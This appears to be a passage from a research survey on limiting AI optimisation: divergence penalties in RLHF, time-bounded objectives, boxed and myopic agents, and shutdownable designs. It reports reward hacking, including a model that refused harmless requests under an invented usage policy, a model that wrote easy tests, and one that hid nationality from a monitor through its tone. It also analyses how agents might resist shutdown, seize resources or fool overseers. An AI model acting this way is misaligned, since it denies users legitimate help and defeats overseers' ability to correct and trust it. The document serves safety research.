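Even with a perfect reference policy, the reward would still contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can make up for them. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty can make up for the errors depends mainly on how often the reference policy produces outputs with extremely large errors.

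A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, an agent can make its average proxy reward arbitrarily high with almost no divergence. It picks a very high threshold $t$ and raises the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average. As $t$ rises, the agent needs to produce such outputs less often, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

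The table shows how much an agent must diverge to gain at least about 10 points in this way. Under the reference policy, the chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold | How often the agent exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
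| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the agent behaves like the reference policy in all but one of every 100,000 outputs, and the remaining one has an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot have a much higher average true value. The high scores must then come from errors, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while people gain almost nothing. The formula for the best policy also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed.

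The penalty does work under more favourable conditions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. Without independence, this result can fail even when the tails are light. For example, if large errors occur only among outputs of middling quality, the highest-scoring outputs will be middling ones.

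Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, in one case across 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched for strings of tokens that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the trusted policy by more than 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

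The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores exist close to the reference policy, but training may not find them. A designer can also rule them out by capping the reward. The drawback is that when the real stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, a capped reward gives an agent no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Kwa and colleagues also note that other researchers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation of reward models, and think this is most likely because errors and true value are not independent in practice.

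*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more broadly that developers never have a full mathematical description of the gap between what they want and what they train for, so they cannot tell in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm. The paper calls for a fixed limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems. However, a gap that developers cannot fully describe may not be dangerous, and tests like Kwa and colleagues' can narrow the uncertainty. But those tests measured the reward models' scores, while the theorem depends on the models' errors, which nobody can measure without already knowing the true value of each output.

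## What divergence penalties have done in language-model training

Developers have widely used one of these penalties, the KL penalty, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's comparisons of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on the reward model. The penalty keeps the language model close to a reference policy, usually the same model before this last stage. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, give the usual reasons for adding the penalty. Without it, a model may exploit the reward model's errors, write degenerate text or lose the variety in its answers. Preventing these problems is a much narrower aim than limiting a system's effects on the world.

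### How far a model can usefully move

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. As a language model trained against a proxy, its proxy score kept rising, but its gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

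$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, for example, the score peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats. A 2024 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the same curve fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

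These curves suggest that a model should not move too far from its starting point, but they don't show that a penalty is the best way to prevent that. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and found that, at a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score, so its effect was like ending training early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings.

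The right stopping point depends on how much people have told the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the cap on divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In the most favourable case, with $p=1$, 300,000 comparisons support a cap of about 13.3 nats and a gain of at most 5.2 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises the useful cap to only 15.6 nats and the greatest possible gain by 8%.

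In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The researchers changed the policy by picking the best of many answers or by reweighting its probabilities, so the fit is weaker evidence of how reinforcement learning behaves during training.

### Varying the weight of the penalty

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward model with a language model that graded each answer from 0 to 9. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge and used a much larger model as the gold judge. They tried KL weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. Reward hacking was similar at every weight.

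All four weights were fairly light, however. The training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. A weight of 0.1 then lets an answer become roughly 22,000 times as likely for each extra standard deviation of reward, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The sweep is good evidence that a light penalty can fail, but it covers only one judge and one model and includes no heavier penalties.

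The same researchers found another hack when they used judges that reason before grading. One model learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks. The model also beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A divergence penalty should discourage such answers, because ordinary models almost never write them. However, the sweep did not include the reasoning judges.

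*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed that a heavier penalty can also do harm, using a tiny model that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 problems, an automatic checker gave the same reward to the right answer and to one wrong answer. The ideal KL-penalised policy therefore multiplies both answers' probabilities by the same factor, which preserves the starting model's mix of correct and incorrect ways to earn the reward. If the starting model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the rewarded wrong one 5% of the time, the right answer stays exactly eight times as likely at any penalty weight.

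Whether that helps depends on where training would otherwise lead:

- When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training without a penalty cut the wrong share of rewarded answers from about 13% to 2.5%. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so each rejection elsewhere made that answer less likely everywhere. A KL weight of 0.3 removed this benefit, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.
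- When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, nothing pushed against it. At one learning rate, the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points on average, and the starting mix would have been far better.

The model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers themselves. The algebra about equal rewards holds for models of any size, but the accuracy figures may not carry over to large ones.

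### Where the penalty helped, and a rival

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, got better results from the KL penalty, though not with every kind of reward. They compared it with a method that does not tie the model to its starting point. Their idea is that hacks tend to be sharp peaks, where a slight change to the model's parameters would lose much of the reward. Gradient regularisation therefore subtracts a penalty for steepness:

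$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r]-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $J$ is its average under the current model, $\nabla_\phi J$ is the rate at which that average changes with the parameters $\phi$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The table gives win rates against reference answers for the reward-model experiments and test accuracy for the mathematics tasks.

| Source of reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
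|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

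In the fourth row, the penalty prevented a collapse. The model got 37.5% of the problems right before training and 1.9% after training without a penalty. Stopping that run earlier might have avoided much of the damage, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding. But in the reward-model tests the researchers stopped runs early, and the penalty still added several points. They also searched for the best strength of each method, which may help explain why they found a benefit where Liu and colleagues did not.

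Gradient regularisation came out ahead in every row, but its supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The method could also favour a hack that lies in a broad region where the reward changes little. Its drawback for anyone who wants restraint is that a model can move far from any trusted behaviour as long as the reward changes gently around the model's new behaviour.

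In one variant of the KL penalty, developers periodically replace the reference policy with the current model. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. After a few replacements, though, the reference is no longer a policy that anyone chose to trust, and the penalty mainly helps training run smoothly.

### Why some developers drop it

The last two rows of the table help explain why several recent recipes for reasoning models omit the penalty. When a program can check whether an answer is right, the reward has fewer errors for the model to exploit, and developers want the model to move far from its starting behaviour. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. Liu and colleagues left it out by default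 because it had not improved performance.

Models can exploit fixed rules too. Without any regularisation, one of Ackermann and colleagues' models concentrated on the easy reward for correct formatting, which hurt its accuracy. Another kept improving on easy problems but got worse at hard ones. The multiplication tests give a more direct example, in which the checker accepts wrong answers.

Another objection to the penalty is that it leaves the bad reward in place. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that staying near a reference policy suppresses useful improvements and does not address what the system should optimise. Their method considers many reward functions close to the learned one and looks for a policy that would not fall far short of the best available policy under any of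 them. In practice, it adds a bonus to some answers' rewards.

In tests, the method reached a peak gold improvement of 1.43, against 1.27 for a standard algorithm. It still uses KL divergence, but as a measure of how far the model has moved, and it relies less on the reward model as that distance grows. This only partly fixed the problem, because the proxy showed an improvement of 2.53 when the gold improvement was 1.43, and quality could still fall if training went too far.

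The objection is sound when developers can improve the reward, but the collapse to 1.9% shows that limiting the damage is still useful when they can't.

### Penalising the states a policy reaches

All these penalties compare what two policies do at each step. *Correlated Proxies* proposes comparing their occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time, with later visits discounted. Two policies can choose nearly the same actions and still have very different occupancy measures.

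Suppose the trusted controller of an insulin pump gives a slightly high or a slightly low dose with equal probability, and a trained controller gives the low dose 55% of the time. The KL divergence between their choices is only 0.005 nats per step, but after 1,000 steps the trained controller has given about 100 more low doses than high ones, and the patient may be very ill. A penalty on states would depend on the patient's glucose level, which the KL divergence between the controllers' choices does not measure.

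The paper also replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which squares probabilities:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}-1$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the trained and trusted policies. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, less than the 0.37 nats for raising a common event from 50% to 90%. The corresponding chi-squared divergences are about 100 and 0.64, so a chi-squared penalty is much better suited than a KL penalty to discouraging rare disasters.

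The main theorem applies when the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ in the situations that the trusted policy visits. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be the trained policy's gains over the trusted one, each in standard deviations of that reward under the trusted policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

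With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement. There is also a proof that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a bound.

They tested the idea in five environments, each with a proxy that leaves something out:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved freely.
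- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions.
- In a simulator of diabetes patients, it put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a chatbot test, a small reward model was the proxy for a larger one.
- In a gridworld, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes looked watered.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) at each method's best penalty strength. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

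| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

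Every penalty in the table prevented the worst hacking. The choice of penalty mattered most in the glucose task, where the penalty on actions did no better than the trusted policy and the penalty on states closed about 86% of the gap between that policy and training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the penalty on states closed only about 11% of the gap.

The researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty strengths, which a designer could not do. However, the penalty on states also worked over a wider range of strengths. This penalty is harder to compute because a second network has to learn to tell the two policies' experiences apart. That network's errors also affect the penalty.

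Penalising actions and penalising states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, so the chatbot row shows only the effect of changing from KL to chi-squared. The two penalties differ for agents that use tools over many steps, because an agent's early actions change the states it reaches later.

### Side effects in the world

The language-model studies measured the quality of text or the accuracy of answers. None recorded changes to files, accounts or other people's work. The traffic and glucose tests come closest to measuring such side effects, because their proxies left out harms such as stranded drivers and sick patients. But in those tests, the harm was part of the true reward that the penalty was meant to protect, and the trusted policy was already reasonably safe.

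The multiplication result suggests that a KL penalty would not make an agent more careful about side effects that its reward ignores. Suppose developers rewarded an office agent like those in *Task Success Is Not Enough* only for success, so that a success with an unauthorised change earned as much as a careful one. On every task, the ideal KL-penalised policy would keep the reference policy's ratio between these two kinds of success. The agent would succeed more often but overstep in the same share of its successes. Training without the penalty could make that share smaller or larger. To reduce it reliably, developers would need a more careful reference policy or a reward that is lower when the agent makes an unauthorised change.

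## Limiting an objective in time

A time-bounded objective changes the agent's goal, whereas impact and divergence penalties keep the goal and penalize some ways of pursuing it. In the earlier example of a system that earned a point for every year an outcome lasted, a ten-year horizon was enough to make guarding the outcome not worth the effort.

### Charging for time

One design scores the agent on the state of the world at a time $T$, which the agent chooses, and charges it for the time it takes. The agent maximises

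$$U(T)-\lambda T$$

where $T$ is physical time since the start and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of it. The utility $U$ has to have a highest and a lowest possible value. An agent that stops at once scores at least $U_{\min}$, and one that runs until $T$ scores at most $U_{\max}-\lambda T$. Running can therefore beat stopping at once only if

$$T\le\frac{U_{\max}-U_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

Suppose progress is quick at first and then slows, so that $U=1-e^{-T/10}$, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The longest possible run is 100 units of time. The agent keeps working as long as another unit adds more than 0.01 to $U$, so it stops at $T=10\ln 10\approx 23$, with 90% of the available utility and a score of 0.67. A designer setting a fixed deadline would have to guess when returns would tail off, but here the agent finds that point itself. The stopping time is also fairly insensitive to $\lambda$. Cutting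 $\lambda$ to 0.001 raises the longest possible run to 1,000 but the stopping time only to 46. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 or above, however, the agent never starts.

Time is a useful quantity to limit because it is a single number, unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's millions of variables, and does not depend on what people value. A limit on physical time is also harder to evade than a limit on computing steps, because a job that the agent hands to another machine still takes time.

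But a time penalty can give an agent a reason to seize resources, because they would let it finish sooner. Suppose the agent could work ten times as fast by taking over other people's computers. It would then stop after 4.6 units with a score of 0.94, which is 0.27 more than before, so it would have reason to spend up to 27 units of time on the takeover. The ceiling rules out a takeover that needs 200 units, but not a fast one.

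The agent may also leave a successor. If $U$ values a state partly for what it will lead to, the agent can build a powerful machine, stop almost immediately and score well because of what the machine will do. A designer could replace $U$ with a reward for past achievements that ends at $T$, so that a successor's later work earns nothing. But the agent could still use helpers before $T$ and would have no reason to switch them off afterwards.

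Doubt about the time causes stranger behaviour. Suppose the agent planned to stop at noon, and at one o'clock it still sees a 0.1% chance that its clock is wrong. If noon has passed, nothing it does affects its score, so it acts as if its clock were wrong. Its behaviour gets odder as the theories it has to rely on get less likely.

A designer could add a bonus for being off:

$$U(T)-\lambda T+P(\text{off at }T)$$

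"Off" has to cover every subagent and successor, and nobody has a good objective definition of that. The fallback is to ask whether a person who saw the state of the world at $T$ would agree that they were all off. The same person could also judge whether the world was worse, or in more danger, than at the start. This might give the agent a reason to fool the judge, although an agent penalized for every minute may lose less by being honest. The bonus also widens the range of possible scores, raising the maximum in the example from 100 to 200. Because the objective now depends on human judgement, it is no longer neutral about values.

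Without a clause of this kind, nothing protects the world after $T$. The agent has no incentive to lock in an outcome deliberately, because it gains nothing by preserving one beyond that point. But it would still drain a reservoir that people need next year if that helped it finish today, and it could cause a permanent change by accident. The design also rules out tasks whose benefits come late, unless the designer lengthens the run. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman et al., 2024) makes this objection to shutdown timers in general, arguing that there may be no period long enough for the agent to be useful and short enough to be safe.

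### An episode that ends when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, enforce the time limit with a locked room. Their boxed myopic agent runs on a computer inside the room and picks its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. The agent prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types replies and gives rewards. The button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

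An ordinary reward maximiser could gain by taking control of whatever supplies its reward. The boxed agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are fixed. Power over the outside world is therefore useless to it, including the power to lock in an outcome. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier paper on the design, presented it as the first reinforcement-learning algorithm known to become indifferent to such power in the long run.

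The agent also has to believe this, and it might not. The computer stores past rewards in memory, which someone could alter later. The agent might suspect that the stored number is what counts, and so trick the operator into starting a process that changes it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the theory that the stored number counts fits the agent's experience as well as the true one does.

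Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Modelling the outside world as well as the room should take more memory than modelling the room alone. They prove that if it does, and the penalty on memory is severe enough, the agent will almost certainly eventually settle on a harmless theory. Their evidence for the assumption is thin, and they describe it as preliminary. Across ten standard test environments, agents in larger environments tended to have wider neural networks, but the agents in two environments of the same size had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide.

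The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent does before it settles. Informally, the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world and a vast number of alternatives.

In theory, the restriction makes the agent only slightly less useful. The agent hands control to a human mentor when it expects to learn a lot, does so less and less often, and ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor. However, it earns that reward for convincing the operator, and its objective doesn't count what happens when the operator leaves and acts on its advice. Cohen and colleagues think people can tolerate this because they can discover that an answer is bad and try again. That seems right for a faulty proof, but it is less reassuring for a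 blueprint whose flaw appears only after people have built what it describes.

### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the horizon to a single step. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, and the team worked at Google DeepMind. Their agent learns to choose the action $a$ in state $s$ with the highest

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add up all the rewards that actually followed. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see at each step why the step is a good idea.

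MONA targets reward hacks in which an early action sets up a later one. In a causal model of the training process, a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, reward and approval, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control later ones.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings that they built to tempt the agent.

In a coding task, a language model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program that had to pass them. A judge rewarded correct tests but didn't reward thoroughness. The ordinary model learned to write easy tests that poor programs could pass, so it earned a high measured reward but scored low on a hidden set of good tests. The MONA model, trained on the same reward signals, earned a lower measured reward but scored higher on the hidden tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model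 that it was a bad programmer, which may have affected what it explored.

In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English teacher than for a Welsh one, and it rarely triggered the monitor. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before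 this training.

The last setting was a gridworld with a hole, two boxes and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and scored twice. The one-step agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, agents needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but they still finished it in the intended way over a range of horizons.

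The approval has to come from the overseer's judgement, not from results. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the outcome as the approval. The model being trained learned to sway the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hack returned.

These tests are small, and two of the three involve only two steps, but they show that the hacks came from optimising over several steps, since the rewards were otherwise identical. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits inside one step, such as a program that lists the expected answers, so developers have to keep steps small enough to judge. It also removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks. A model might still carry one out because of a goal or character it picked up elsewhere in training, or because the set-up for the hack happened to look good by itself.

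A MONA agent misses good ideas that no overseer would recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never learn to play it. The agent can still improve on its overseer. If the approval equals how well an expert would do from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But Farquhar and colleagues did not think using MONA was worth the lost ideas for the systems of early 2025.

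MONA removes the AI's incentive to bring about lock-in by a route the overseer doesn't understand, but an overseer who wanted to lock in their own rule could still approve every step.

### No preference about when the run ends

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes letting an agent plan any distance ahead and removing only its preferences about how long it runs. A run's length is the time until people shut the agent down. The agent has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Preference is defined here by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

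Thornley proves that if such an agent meets some conditions that any competent agent should meet, it never gives up anything it values to make a long or a short run more likely. In the table's example, the agent cares only about making paperclips, and it must give up one paperclip at the start to resist shutdown.

| Choice | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
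|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices within each column, and allowing shutdown is better in both columns, so it lets people shut it down even though its goal is badly wrong.

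The result requires that resisting shutdown use up some resource, such as time or energy, which Thornley thinks it nearly always does. One exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of the off-switch merely because the site is convenient. Putting several switches in different places would deal with that. Another is an agent that arranges in advance for a robot to keep it running if a particular piece of good news arrives. Thornley expects this to be rare, since the arrangement also uses resources.

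The agent remains useful because it can invest. It behaves as though it can't affect the chance of shutdown, so if it can make $1 now or $3 in the next step, it waits for the $3. The same behavior makes it reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100. Honest work brings in about $100 on average and theft about $3, but the agent steals because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft.

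Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way in nine gridworlds with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They reduced the reward for run lengths that an agent had already chosen often, and they kept it from remembering its choices. An agent's best policy was then to choose the length at random and collect as many coins as it could in that time. The agents learned to do this with not much more training than ordinary agents needed. It is still unclear whether the same training would work on a large model.

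This design removes the agent's incentive to disable an off-switch, but not its incentive to secure an outcome. Shutdown means receiving a particular signal, so, as Thornley points out, the agent will still take care not to be hit by a car. By the same logic, it has a reason to stop people from taking its resources or obstructing its work without using the signal. People can still send the signal, but that helps only if they notice in time and the agent has not already made the outcome permanent.

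### Making shutdown the goal

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with its job as a fallback goal. The AI works inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what software can reach. The inner one is deliberately breakable, and a button just outside it shuts the AI down. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. A weak AI can't reach the button, so it does its job. An AI that has become capable enough to worry people breaks out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

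Each dangerous ability should therefore give the AI an easy way to press the shutdown button. If developers worry that the AI might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public web page that triggers shutdown when the AI visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can let the AI trigger shutdown by solving puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating someone.

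Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this scheme would never build a dangerous system, given four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of abilities, some weaker combination is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test a system in between the two before they build a stronger one.
- That system presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop.

He lists them to show how much the scheme requires. The last one looks especially fragile, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner sandbox.

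The goal of shutting down can also cause unwanted behaviour. An AI might build other AIs to make sure its shutdown had worked, or spend time rearranging the world in favour of its plan. Conitzer suggests adding an impact measure, so that the AI presses the button and does nothing else. Thornley and colleagues object that such an AI might misbehave on purpose to get people to shut it down, or try to ensure that nobody could ever restart it. The last possibility is the most worrying for lock-in. A goal of *staying* off is as open-ended as any other, because someone might turn the AI back on in any future year. The goal should therefore be to press the button and shut down once.

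One drawback is that the AI may waste time looking for a way out when it should be working. Conitzer thinks developers can arrange things so that it soon stops looking. A harder problem is that people might depend on a system for years before it found a way out.

### Goals that cover part of the world

All of these designs assume that an agent can be useful without caring about the whole future. A common argument against this is that competent agents avoid patterns of choice that others could exploit, so they must act as if they were maximising some utility function, and an agent that does that will want to control the world.

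The last step doesn't follow, because a utility function can score the agent's actions, its history, or one small part of the world. Chess programs consider only legal moves, so they never try to hack an opponent's computer, yet they play far better than any human. A trading agent's utility function could assign 1 to copying a reference trader when the trade is legal, 1 to making no trade when it isn't, and 0 to anything else. Companies also have commercial reasons to want agents like this, since a malfunctioning agent with a wide remit could destroy their data.

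This shows that such agents are possible, but not that training will produce them. A developer can check a day's profits quickly, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so it is easier to train on results than on conduct. Narrowing the subject of an agent's goal is not enough either. An agent that cared only about one house would still benefit from any extra power that made the house safer, for as long as its goal covered the house. The goal would also need a time limit, or a limit on the actions the agent considers.

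*Bounded AI might be viable*, a post Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes limiting a system's capabilities as well as its purpose. A drug-discovery assistant has to read papers, search through molecules and design experiments, but it does not have to understand people well enough to manipulate them, or computers well enough to copy itself. People should also be able to interrupt it before any damage spreads beyond its domain.

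A system that lacks the abilities needed for lock-in could not cause it alone, even if its goal were wrong. None of the other designs offers this protection. But abilities are hard to keep apart. In early 2025, Mateusz pointed to a model that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly. Leading models have become more general since then, so developers would probably have to impose the separation themselves, for instance by leaving material on politics and society out of a drug research model's training. The approach also excludes risky work that people don't understand well enough to know where to set the bounds. Mateusz's example is automating AI safety research, although a bounded system might do parts of it.
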